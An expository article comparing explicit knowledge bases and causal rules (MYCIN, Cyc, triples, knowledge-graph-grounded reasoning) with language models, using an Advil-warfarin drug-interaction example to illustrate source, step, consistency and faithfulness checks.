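# Knowledge bases and causal models as aids to checkable AI reasoning

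## What makes knowledge explicit and reasoning checkable

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Whatever it can reproduce about medicine or geography is encoded somewhere in those numbers. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, usually called chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer.

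Explicit knowledge representation is an older way of giving a computer information to reason from. People or programs write facts, rules or causal relations as separate, readable items, and a collection of these items is called a knowledge base. The most common item is the triple, a single fact written in the form subject, relation, object. An example is (ibuprofen, is a, NSAID), where NSAID means nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug, a family of painkillers that also includes aspirin. A knowledge graph is a knowledge base of triples drawn as entities with labelled links between them.

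A language model and a knowledge base may give the same correct answer about ibuprofen, but they differ in how someone else can check it.

### One fact, held two ways

In a knowledge base, a checker can find the fact that ibuprofen is an NSAID by searching for "ibuprofen". The checker can then read the entry directly, edit it by changing one line, and trace it to a source if whoever entered it recorded where it came from (its provenance). Finding, reading, editing and tracing a fact are all much harder when it is stored in a neural network's weights.

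Researchers can locate a fact in a language model's weights only roughly. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes this storage as "distributed but partially localizable". The evidence goes back to 2022, when Meng and colleagues looked for the internal states that most strongly determine an answer. They found that recalling a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, depends heavily on a few modules in the network's middle layers.

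Reading a language model's knowledge usually means asking it questions, and the answers vary. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) reports sending a model 100 identical requests for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model returned about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. Within the first group, a given triple appeared in only 14 runs on average. Asking can also miss knowledge that the model has. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored candidate answers to about 1,700 questions in two ways, using the probabilities visible in the model's output and using a small classifier trained on its internal states. They then counted how often each score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Across three open models, the classifier's score did better by 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14%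 for one model to 57% for another. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The difference is clearest in editing, where the leading methods pick the layer that seems to hold a fact and change its weights. Let W be that layer's weight matrix, k the layer's internal input signal for the subject, and m the output signal that would lead the model to the new answer. The editor computes a small change Δ such that (W + Δ)k comes close to m. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a clean edit must change only the target fact, alter only a few parameters, hold up when the fact is rephrased, and leave the model as a whole no worse. MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two test sets described in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), also check whether the change carries over to related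 facts.

Existing methods fall well short of this. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers and then asked them ordinary questions. On one model, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. Much of the gap arose because the earlier tests fed the model the words of the correct answer while it was answering. After 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to about 10%.

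Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models on negated sentences. For example, they changed a French actress's mother tongue from French to English, then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". With one widely used method, the edited model gave the new answer to 98.2% of plain queries on one dataset and to 69.4% of the negated ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit links a name to a word without regard to the sentence's meaning. Their claim that every method collapses on every dataset goes too far, since the negated figure was 6.2% on a fourth dataset, Wiki-Counterfact. Both groups also used models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Still, editing a triple does not cause this kind of problem. Once someone replaces the object, any program that reasons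 from the store uses the new value on its next run, though conclusions it saved earlier need deleting.

The remaining option is to trace a model's output back to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training text. A match shows overlap, but it may have little to do with why the model produced the sentence. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that the best method for identifying which training examples influenced an answer was worse than a classical keyword search at finding passages that state the fact, although influence and factual support aligned more closely as models grew. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) further trained nine models on a corpus built so that the documents supporting each answer were known. Its system recovered 52.2% of the supporting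 documents in its top ten results, compared with 37.3% for the best existing search method. With a triple, finding the supporting document takes one lookup, provided that somebody recorded the source.

### Rules, ontologies and inference engines

A program that has only triples can retrieve only the facts they state. A rule, in the form IF conditions THEN conclusion, lets the program derive new facts. An ontology fixes the vocabulary by specifying which concepts exist, which fall under others, and what constraints the relations obey. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives a university example in which "every professor is a researcher" is a general axiom and "Mike is a professor" is a statement about one individual. Another axiom makes supervision one-way, so if Mike supervises Bob, Bob cannot supervise Mike.

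An inference engine, the program that applies rules to a knowledge base, can work forward or backward. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the stored facts, looks for a rule whose conditions they satisfy, and adds that rule's conclusion to the store. It repeats this until no rule yields anything new. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question and looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer it. It then treats that rule's conditions as further questions, until each one matches a stored fact or fails.

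Early medical expert systems such as MYCIN had this design, and so does Cyc, a long-running project to write common sense down by hand.

### Is Advil safe with warfarin?

A very small knowledge base will serve as the running example. It has three facts:

- F1: (Advil, contains, ibuprofen), from the maker's label, Haleon's *Advil Tablets Safety Information*
- F2: (ibuprofen, is a, NSAID), from the US drug regulator, in the FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*
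- F3: (warfarin, is a, anticoagulant), that is, a blood thinner, from Uygungül, Ayrik and colleagues' *Determining Risk Factors of Bleeding in Patients on Warfarin Treatment* (2014)

It also has one medical rule:

- R1: IF D is an NSAID and A is an anticoagulant, THEN taking D with A raises the risk of bleeding.

A pharmacist could answer from these four lines. An engine cannot, because R1 concerns drugs and Advil is a product, and because no entry connects "raises the risk of bleeding" with "safe". It needs two more rules that a human reader supplies without noticing:

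- R2: IF P contains D, and taking D with A raises the risk of bleeding, THEN taking P with A raises it too.
- R3: IF taking P with A raises the risk of bleeding, THEN P is not safe with A unless a doctor or pharmacist approves.

The derivation then runs as follows.

1. Ibuprofen is an NSAID. (F2)
2. Warfarin is an anticoagulant. (F3)
3. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. (lines 1 and 2, R1)
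4. Advil contains ibuprofen. (F1)
5. Taking Advil with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. (lines 3 and 4, R2)
6. Advil is not safe with warfarin unless a doctor or pharmacist approves. (line 5, R3)

For comparison, here is an invented free-text answer of the kind that a language model might give:

> Most people take Advil, a common painkiller, without trouble. But warfarin thins the blood and drugs like Advil can irritate the stomach, so taking them together makes bleeding more likely. You should talk to your doctor first.

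Both answers give the same sound advice.

### Four checks

A source check tests whether each premise has a known and acceptable origin. On the derivation, it takes a few minutes and shows that the FDA label alone does not support R1. The label lists anticoagulants among the things that make *stomach* bleeding more likely, while R1 covers bleeding in general. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* provides most of the missing support. Its patients on oral anticoagulants had about 45 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years while taking an NSAID and 17 while not taking one. For warfarin itself, *Comparing the Efficacy and Safety of Apixaban Versus Warfarin* cites a meta-analysis that found an effect in the same direction. R2 rests on the meaning of "contains", and R3 paraphrases the label's instruction to ask a doctor or pharmacist.

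The free-text answer cites no sources. A checker would have to split it into claims and decide which drugs count as "like Advil" before searching for evidence. The search may well succeed, but it would not show where the model got the claims.

If the entry for R1 cited only an unsigned forum post, the conclusion would still be true and the other three checks would still pass, but the record would fail the source check.

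A step check tests whether each step follows from what precedes it. For line 3, a program can do this without medical knowledge by comparing lines 1 and 2 with the conditions of R1. In the free text, only the word "so" marks the inference, and the reader has to add that an irritated stomach can bleed and that thinned blood is slow to clot. A pharmacist does that at once, but a program can't check the step until somebody translates the text into logic. The free text does give a mechanism, which the six lines lack. The record would fail only this check if a faulty engine applied R1 without testing whether ibuprofen is an NSAID, leaving line 1 out of the log. Every premise in the log would have a good source, there would be no contradictions, and the log would accurately describe what the engine did, but line 3 would not follow from the lines before it.

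The consistency check tests whether the statements can all be true together. F1 to F3 pass trivially, because plain triples contain no "not" and so cannot contradict each other. Conflict becomes possible once a knowledge base includes negative statements or axioms like the one on supervision. In the free text, "most people take it without trouble" and "makes bleeding more likely" are compatible, but they are vague enough that a reader has to judge whether they conflict.

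*Drug-drug interactions and risk of bleeding among inpatients on warfarin therapy* found no statistically significant association between the interactions it recorded and bleeding, but notes that many other studies did find one for NSAIDs. A careless editor could realistically enter this as "taking an NSAID with warfarin does not raise the risk of bleeding". The new entry comes from a respectable source, the six lines still follow from one another, and the engine still used them to reach its answer. But the store now contradicts line 3. A stricter source check that compared the entry with the article's wording would have caught the mistake earlier, because failing to find an effect is weaker than finding that there is none.

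The faithfulness check tests whether the written reasoning produced the answer. An inference engine is almost guaranteed to pass, because its derivation is a log of its computation. If F2 is deleted and the engine is run again, the answer disappears. With a chain of thought, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and the text does not show whether the answer depended on the reasoning. The model may instead have learned its advice from training text in which "Advil" and "warfarin" often appear near a warning. Experimenters therefore alter or cut the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. A later section gives the measurements.

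A structured record can also fail the faithfulness check. If a language model produces its answer first, then looks up the entries and prints the same six lines, the record passes the other three checks, but deleting F2 doesn't change the answer. Reading the record wouldn't reveal this, because the faithfulness check requires access to the process that produced the answer, while the other three require only the record and its sources.

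### True, complete and understandable are separate matters

A claim is explicit once it is stored in readable form, even if it is false. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes an attempt to write out the knowledge in the weights of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. A program asked the model for triples about Vannevar Bush, then for triples about each new entity in the replies, and repeated this for ten layers. This produced 100 million triples on 6.1 million entities and cost about $14,000 in fees. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% correct and 14% wrong. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, also found 75% accuracy, well below the model's 90.2% on a standard test of general knowledge. One triple names William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Anyone can now find and read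 that error, which is an improvement over leaving it in the weights, but they still can't trace it to any source other than GPT-4.1.

R1 shows a milder form of the problem because it treats all NSAIDs alike. *A Model for Estimating the Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* gives odds ratios for such bleeding from 20.67 for ketorolac to 1.16 for celecoxib, and the celecoxib estimate is statistically compatible with no added risk. The rule also omits the size of the increase, whereas the Danish cohort of 51,794 patients on anticoagulants in *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* had about twice as much gastrointestinal bleeding with NSAIDs as without them. "Raises the risk" is defensible, but it is a causal claim based largely on observed associations, a difficulty that causal graphs address.

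Completeness, or coverage, is the share of a domain's facts and questions that a representation can express and contains. The example store has no entry for naproxen, another NSAID on the FDA label, so no rule applies to a query about naproxen with warfarin. An engine that treats whatever it cannot derive as false would then report no added risk, which is wrong and dangerous. Large stores have gaps too. Marriage is symmetric, yet Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16% of the spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5 had a matching triple in the reverse direction. When they asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing ones, it gave the right name 9% of the time. A rule that spouse is symmetric would add the missing triples automatically, but it would also add the reverse of every incorrect one.

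Size also limits how much of a knowledge base a person can check. Someone reading one triple per second nonstop would need about three years for GPTKB v1.5 and about 51 years for the 1.62 billion assertions in Wikidata, the volunteer-edited knowledge base linked to Wikipedia. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a later knowledge base drawn from a language model, which is smaller than GPTKB v1.5 at 38.4 million triples. Its interface for browsing and querying makes it practical to look up an entry, but nobody will review the whole knowledge base.

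Single entries can be obscure too. In the manual check of GPTKB v1.5, some triples could not be judged true or false, mostly because parts of them made no sense. An entry that is clear to one reader may also mean nothing to another. Confalonieri and Guizzardi point out that every explanation relies on the recipient's background knowledge. A patient who doesn't know the term NSAID can follow the form of the six lines above and still not know whether line 1 is true.

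## Reasoning from a hand-built knowledge base

The Advil example had three facts and three rules. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a medical program that worked the same way but had hundreds of rules. It advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Specialists supplied the rules, the doctor entered the facts about the patient, and an inference engine derived everything else.

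### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN reasoned mainly by backward chaining from goals such as identifying an organism, and it prompted the doctor with questions as it went. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, calls the program's record of this search a history tree. Each node holds one goal and the questions and rules the program tried for it. If a rule failed, the node also shows which condition stopped it.

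The doctor could type WHY to climb this tree and HOW to go down it. In a sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints Rule 037, which it is using to find the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. When the doctor asks HOW it concluded that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it names Rule 027. For the staining result, which the doctor had entered, it prints "You said so" and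 the number of the question.

The .8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. In another example, the record shows belief that an organism was *E. coli* rising from 0.47 after one rule to 0.55 after a second and 0.74 after a third.

Like the Advil derivation, such a trace passes the step check and the faithfulness check. The source check is harder because every branch ends either in something the doctor typed or in a rule, and the rule may have no visible support. William Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. MYCIN also couldn't explain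 its order of work, because it tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them.

The uniform format also hid differences in the kind of evidence behind the rules. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective on the project, a program with only such rules cannot distinguish a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness) from a chance association (left-handed people at one hospital have had more *E. coli* infections). MYCIN's rules had slots for an author and a justification, so a person could sometimes find out more about a rule's basis. Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later wrote that it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

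The retrospective reports that studies found MYCIN's decisions excellent. In one, infectious disease specialists rated treatment plans without knowing that a program had written some of them. The team had first intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

### Cyc's assertions, contexts and arguments

Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, covers everyday knowledge that writers assume and rarely state, whereas MYCIN covered one branch of medicine. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe how Cyc's staff collect this knowledge. For example, the staff might read that somebody led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff write that down, generalize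 it as far as they can while keeping it usually true (animals have heads), and enter it in CycL, a formal logical language.

Every assertion in Cyc belongs to a context, or microtheory, which holds shared assumptions such as a date, a place or somebody's beliefs. Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in its real-world context. About 10,000 contexts have names. When a new entry seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the editor, who works out which contexts each is true in. Cyc therefore has to check consistency only within one context at a time. However, a careless editor can clear an alert about two incompatible drug warnings by putting them in separate contexts, even if one of them is false everywhere.

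Almost all of Cyc's entries are true only by default, so its engine collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose Fred lives in Vitoria, a city in Spain. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. But in Lenat and Marcus's example, most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, which is an argument that Fred does. Cyc chooses the second argument because it is more specific. A checker can read both arguments and the reason for the choice.

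Defaults weaken long arguments because each one can have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If an argument needs 100 independent premises and each holds 99.9% of the time, all of them hold about 90% of the time. If each holds 95% of the time, all of them hold less than 1% of the time. A trace can therefore be weak evidence for its conclusion even when every step follows, though the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

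### Lenat and Marcus's case for combining the two

Their argument has four premises:

1. Where errors are costly, people should trust an AI system only if it can explain each answer step by step, down to premises with a known source. (This is one of 16 capabilities they require.)
2. A system that reasons from explicit entries can do this.
3. Language models cannot.
4. Explicit systems lack the breadth, fluency and speed of language models.

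They conclude that a trustworthy general AI will need both.

Demanding an explanation before trusting any system is too strict. Clancey reports that physicians very often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. Lenat and Marcus themselves exempt calculators and calendar apps from almost all their requirements because users understand what to trust them with. A long record of correct results can also justify trust. The demand for explanations is more convincing where mistakes are discovered late or never, because no such record can build up. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a clinical advice program, but the survey did not measure whether explanations help doctors catch bad advice.

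Explicit systems supply derivations that people can audit, with the gaps that Clancey found. Common-sense entries have little sourcing, though, because Cyc's staff obtained many of them by introspection. Introspection is good enough for "horses have heads" but less satisfying for "people love their children", both of which are the paper's examples.

Lenat and Marcus support their claim about language models partly with mistakes made by 2023 chatbots. For instance, ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Such examples quickly become outdated, but the objection that their answers lack provenance has held up better. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Position* for systems that retrieve documents before answering. They argue that a reader can verify what the documents say, but not how the model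 reasoned from them. They go too far in claiming that only explicit knowledge can be verified, since a reader can run a program's tests or check a proof without knowing how its author arrived at it.

Lenat and Marcus propose five ways to combine the systems:

- Cyc challenges a language model's statements and rejects false ones.
- Cyc generates millions or billions of commonsense statements as training data for a language model, or removes falsehoods from existing training data.
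- A language model drafts new entries for Cyc. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had already translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, but in its version the date did the touching.
- Cyc derives further consequences from a conversation and passes them to the model to put into words.
- Cyc looks for an explanation of a result found by other means. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it took statistical links between mutations and diseases and searched for a biological chain connecting them. Some chains predicted other signs, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in patient records.

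These proposals are not equally useful for checking. Training a model on Cyc's output may make the model more accurate, but it puts the knowledge back into weights, where nobody can trace it. In the Cleveland Clinic project, the chain could support the statistical link without describing how anyone found it, so it justified the link but could not pass a faithfulness check. When Cyc rejects a statement or derives a new one, its derivation remains available. But someone must first translate the model's sentence correctly into CycL, and this step can introduce errors, which a later section examines.

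### Why an expressive logic is slow

"Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" look alike in English, but all Swedes share one king. Logic marks the difference by the order of two symbols, ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"):

- ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → KingOf(x, y))
- ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x MotherOf(x, y))

CycL can express both sentences, which a plain triple cannot. It can also express statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes.

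This range makes reasoning harder. A general theorem prover combines statements to get new ones, which it can then combine again. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step from Cyc's knowledge base could yield tens of billions of conclusions. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that for first-order logic, which includes both sentences above, no program can always tell when a conclusion does *not* follow, so a search that has found no proof may just need more time. Most developers therefore choose a more limited language, such as triples, and give up whatever it can't express.

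Cyc's developers kept the expressive language and avoided the general prover where they could. They store extra copies of assertions in forms that suit more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One of these handles transitive relations, such as location. To tell whether Austin is in the Milky Way, the general prover might have to follow dozens of links from place to larger place. The specialized reasoner has worked out these chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. On each problem, Cyc runs the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, and repeats this until it has an answer or reaches its time limit.

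The general prover was meant as a last resort. Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row reached it and ran out of time, so the team switched it off about a decade before the paper. Cyc lost nothing in practice, but its engine can now miss a conclusion that follows from its entries if no specialized reasoner finds it. A checker must also trust each reasoner's code as well as the CycL text, and sometimes the reasoner's own copy of the facts, which must be updated whenever the original changes.

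The evidence that this design works comes mostly from the people who built it. Lenat ran Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, and the paper gives no benchmark scores or timings to support its claim that Cyc reasons in real time. In a tribute to Lenat, who died in 2023, Marcus calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure, describes its implementation as unwieldy, and says that its biggest problem for academics is that it is proprietary. He also quotes Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus, who works outside the company, calls Cyc the most advanced knowledge base in expressiveness, but this praise is for what Cyc can represent and doesn't address its speed or accuracy. MYCIN was better tested, but it supports a more modest claim, that simple rules and backward chaining can reach expert level in a narrow field.

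### Who writes the entries

The main obstacle for such systems has been turning what people know into formal entries, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Cyc's tens of millions of hand-written assertions took 2,000 person-years over four decades. By 2002 the project had used 600 person-years and $60 million. At that rate, the full 2,000 person-years would have cost about $200 million. When Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell.

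Well-chosen rules save some of the labour of entering facts by hand. Cyc's staff loaded the standard biological classification and added a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. Cyc can then infer that no moose is a mouse. Without the rule, it would need a separate statement for every pair of animals and plants, about 100 million of them for the 10,000 most common kinds.

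Language models now offer a much cheaper source of entries. GPTKB v1.5, described earlier, was cheap to produce but contained many errors. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) tried a more controlled method. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4.5 access to an ontology of about 9,000 concepts that had taken three decades to build, then had it process a short text on replacing a fuse on a ship.

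Their language analyser flagged the words and meanings missing from its dictionary, and Claude proposed entries for them. For "holder", the sentence "Insert the fuse into the holder" showed that the word must name a physical object or a place. Claude chose the existing concept CONTAINER and added that a holder is an instrument for holding. Each proposal then had to pass a check that it used concepts and properties the ontology allows, and all nine dictionary entries and both new concepts passed.

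This is encouraging but weak evidence. Nirenburg and colleagues did not measure accuracy at scale, and Claude handled every step, including those that a separate program could do by rule. The tests also check whether an entry fits the ontology, not whether it is true. One accepted entry lists "fuse" under CIRCUIT-BREAKER with some added constraints, although a fuse melts and must be replaced, while a breaker can be reset.

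Provenance is what suffers most when a model writes the entries. Nirenburg and colleagues call their account of Claude's steps a reconstruction after the fact and do not claim that the model worked that way. The account attributes the door in the new concept POWER-PANEL to the phrase "open the panel", which does not occur in the fuse text. The phrase may come from other sentences in the system's collection, but a reader cannot tell. An accurate source field for the entry would list the model, the prompt and the text, which would show where the entry came from but give no reason to believe it.

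A person can supply that reason by checking the entry against an independent source and signing it. Nirenburg and colleagues hope people will validate entries instead of writing them. At one minute per entry, 25 million entries would take about 200 person-years, a tenth of the work that went into Cyc. A minute may be enough to check "animals have heads", but the bleeding rule in the Advil example needed several medical studies.

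### What a missing entry means

Any knowledge base will lack most facts, so its designers must decide what the engine should conclude when a fact is missing. A statement that the engine cannot derive counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. In the Advil example, a closed-world engine asked about naproxen would report no added risk, while an open-world engine would report that the risk is unknown.

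The closed-world assumption is reasonable when somebody keeps a list complete. If an airline's timetable shows no flight at three o'clock, there is none. Designers can also apply the assumption to only part of a knowledge base. A drug label must list every active ingredient, so an engine can safely conclude that Advil contains no aspirin if the label doesn't list it. The engine can still treat the label's list of drug interactions as possibly incomplete.

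Lenat and Marcus want an AI system to distinguish failing to conclude something from concluding that it is false. Yet Cyc's rule about animal groups draws a negative conclusion when the knowledge base has no link between two groups. If the staff had forgotten to enter that mice are rodents, the rule would have implied that no mouse is a rodent. MYCIN had a related limit because it could name only the 120 organisms on a fixed list.

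A conclusion drawn from a missing entry is harder to check because there is no entry to read or trace. Checking the source means finding out who vouched that the list was complete, and when. A new entry can also overturn the conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding premises never removes anything that already follows. And if a closed-world engine treats a timeout as a "no", it can report a true statement as false even when the store contains all the facts needed to prove it.

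## Tying a language model's steps to a knowledge graph

MYCIN and Cyc left the reasoning to an inference engine, which can work only with formal rules and questions. Most large knowledge graphs hold many triples but few rules, and most people ask questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore let the language model do the reasoning and tried to tie each of its steps to a stored triple. A step that matches an entry in the graph is grounded, and a chain of grounded steps forms a path. In the Advil example, F1 and F2 form a two-link path: Advil → contains → ibuprofen → is a → NSAID.

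Most experiments use two question sets, WebQSP and the harder Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), whose questions require following up to four links in the graph. The graph is usually Freebase, a general-purpose knowledge base of about 88 million entities and 126 million triples, which Google has since shut down.

### Exploring the graph one link at a time

In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) had a model search the graph without any extra training. One of their examples amounts to asking for Australia's majority party, but the question names only Canberra. The search goes as follows:

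1. The model picks out the entities in the question, here Canberra.
2. A program lists every relation attached to Canberra. The model scores them and keeps the best three (capital of, country, territory).
3. The program looks up where those relations lead, and the model again keeps the most promising entities (Australia and the Australian Capital Territory).
4. The model judges whether the paths so far are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new entities, up to a limit of three links.

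If the search reaches the limit without success, the model answers from memory. With three paths and three links, one question can take up to 22 calls to the model. The average on CWQ was 14.3.

In the Canberra example, the graph has no triple for the majority party. The search finds that Anthony Albanese is prime minister, and the model supplies his party from memory. Sun and colleagues present this as a strength, since the model fills a gap in the graph. It is also a weakness for a checker, who cannot use the graph to confirm the step that determines the answer.

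### Planning the relations first

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model plans the full sequence of relations to follow before any lookup, without naming entities. For "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?", the plan is child of → has son. A program then finds every path in the graph that starts at Justin Bieber and follows this plan, and the model reads the paths and writes an answer with an explanation. Relations change less often than the facts stored under them, so an old plan can still retrieve new facts.

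An untrained model has no information about which relations Freebase contains, so the team fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions with known answers. They used the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer as the correct plans. But a short path can still lead to a wrong answer. Child of → has son leads to Justin Bieber's brother but also back to Bieber himself, and no triple records that a person isn't his own brother, so the model has to rule him out when it reads the paths.

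### Allowing only paths that exist

In both designs the model can still misreport what it found. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, removed that possibility by restricting what the model can write. A program first lists all paths of up to two links from the entities in the question. It stores them in a prefix tree, a structure that shows at each point how a stored path could continue. Whenever the model is about to write a token (a word or piece of a word), the program computes

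score(t) = P(t | text so far) × C(t),

where P is the model's own probability for token t, and C(t) is 1 if adding t still gives the beginning of a stored path and 0 if it doesn't.

Trying this on "Is Advil safe with warfarin?" exposes a limit straight away. Rule R1 joins two conditions, that one drug is an NSAID and the other an anticoagulant, and a path can't express such a rule because it follows one link at a time. So suppose that somebody has saved the rule's conclusion as a fourth triple, F4: (ibuprofen, raises bleeding risk with, warfarin). If each word is one token, the model's options are these:

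| Path so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Advil, warfarin |
| Advil → | contains |
| Advil → contains → | ibuprofen |
| Advil → contains → ibuprofen → | is, raises, or stop |
| Advil → contains → ibuprofen → is a → | NSAID |
| Advil → contains → ibuprofen → raises bleeding risk with → | warfarin |

Suppose that after "contains" the model gives acetaminophen, a different painkiller, a probability of 0.6 and ibuprofen 0.3. The constraint reduces acetaminophen's probability to zero, so the model writes ibuprofen. The path is now correct, but it no longer shows what the model would have written without the constraint. If F1 wrongly listed aspirin as the ingredient, the constraint would force the model to write aspirin, even if its weights gave ibuprofen a much higher probability.

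The model has a choice only at the start and after "ibuprofen". If it continues with "is a NSAID", the path is grounded but doesn't include warfarin. Once the path ends, the model writes a candidate answer without the constraint, so it could follow the right path and still write that Advil is safe. The system produces ten paths with candidate answers this way. A second, general-purpose model then reads them and writes the final answer, also without a constraint. The path doesn't include rule R2, which carries the risk from ibuprofen to Advil, or rule R3, which goes from "raises the risk" to "not safe". The models have to supply both rules themselves, and that step isn't visible.

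The constraint alone also doesn't lead a model to useful paths. Luo and Zhao's team fine-tuned the model that writes the paths. When they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning, the system found a right answer to only 28% of WebQSP questions. ChatGPT, which wrote the final answers in that test, found one for 59% without the graph. Every path existed in Freebase, but so many were irrelevant that they made ChatGPT's answers much worse.

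### Results on the two main question sets

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| System | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain of thought, no graph | 67.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4 with Think-on-Graph | 82.6 | 67.6 or 69.5 |
| ChatGPT, no graph, as tested in *Reasoning on Graphs* | 66.8 | 39.9 |
| ChatGPT reading paths from trained plans | 81.5 | 52.7 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to plan and answer | 85.7 | 62.6 |
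| ChatGPT, no graph, as tested in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* | 59.3 | 34.7 |
| ChatGPT, no graph, most consistent of several answers | 83.5 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT with graph-constrained paths | 92.6 | 72.7 |

(*Think-on-Graph* gives both CWQ figures for GPT-4, because two of its tables swap the results of two variants of the method.)

The graph helped in every comparison, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. On WebQSP, graph-constrained paths scored 33 points higher than ChatGPT answering once, but only 9 points higher than ChatGPT answering several times and keeping the most consistent answer. Sun and colleagues measured 61.1% on WebQSP for that second no-graph method, while Luo and Zhao's team reported 83.5%. Scoring probably explains part of the gap, since Sun's team required an exact match, while Luo and Zhao's team counted a question as correct if any right answer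 appeared among the predictions. The rows are therefore safer to compare within one paper than across papers.

All of these models are now old. The designs matter more than the scores, because they differ in what they leave unchecked.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Both papers by Luo call their method's reasoning faithful. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, this means that the written path exists in the graph. The method scores 100% on that measure because the model cannot write any other path. The faithfulness check introduced earlier instead tests whether the path produced the answer.

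In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, it wrote that his place of birth was Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The written path can hardly have produced that answer. With the constraint, the model wrote Mobile in both the path and the answer. The path is now correct, but the answer may still have come from the same memory as before. Correcting the path also removed the mismatch, which was the only sign that the model didn't need the path to answer.

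Right answers with paths that aren't in the graph were probably common. When Luo and colleagues removed the constraint on CWQ, the share of right answers stayed almost the same, but only 48.1% of those answers came with a path that exists in Freebase. On WebQSP, accuracy also fell clearly, so the constraint did help the model find answers there.

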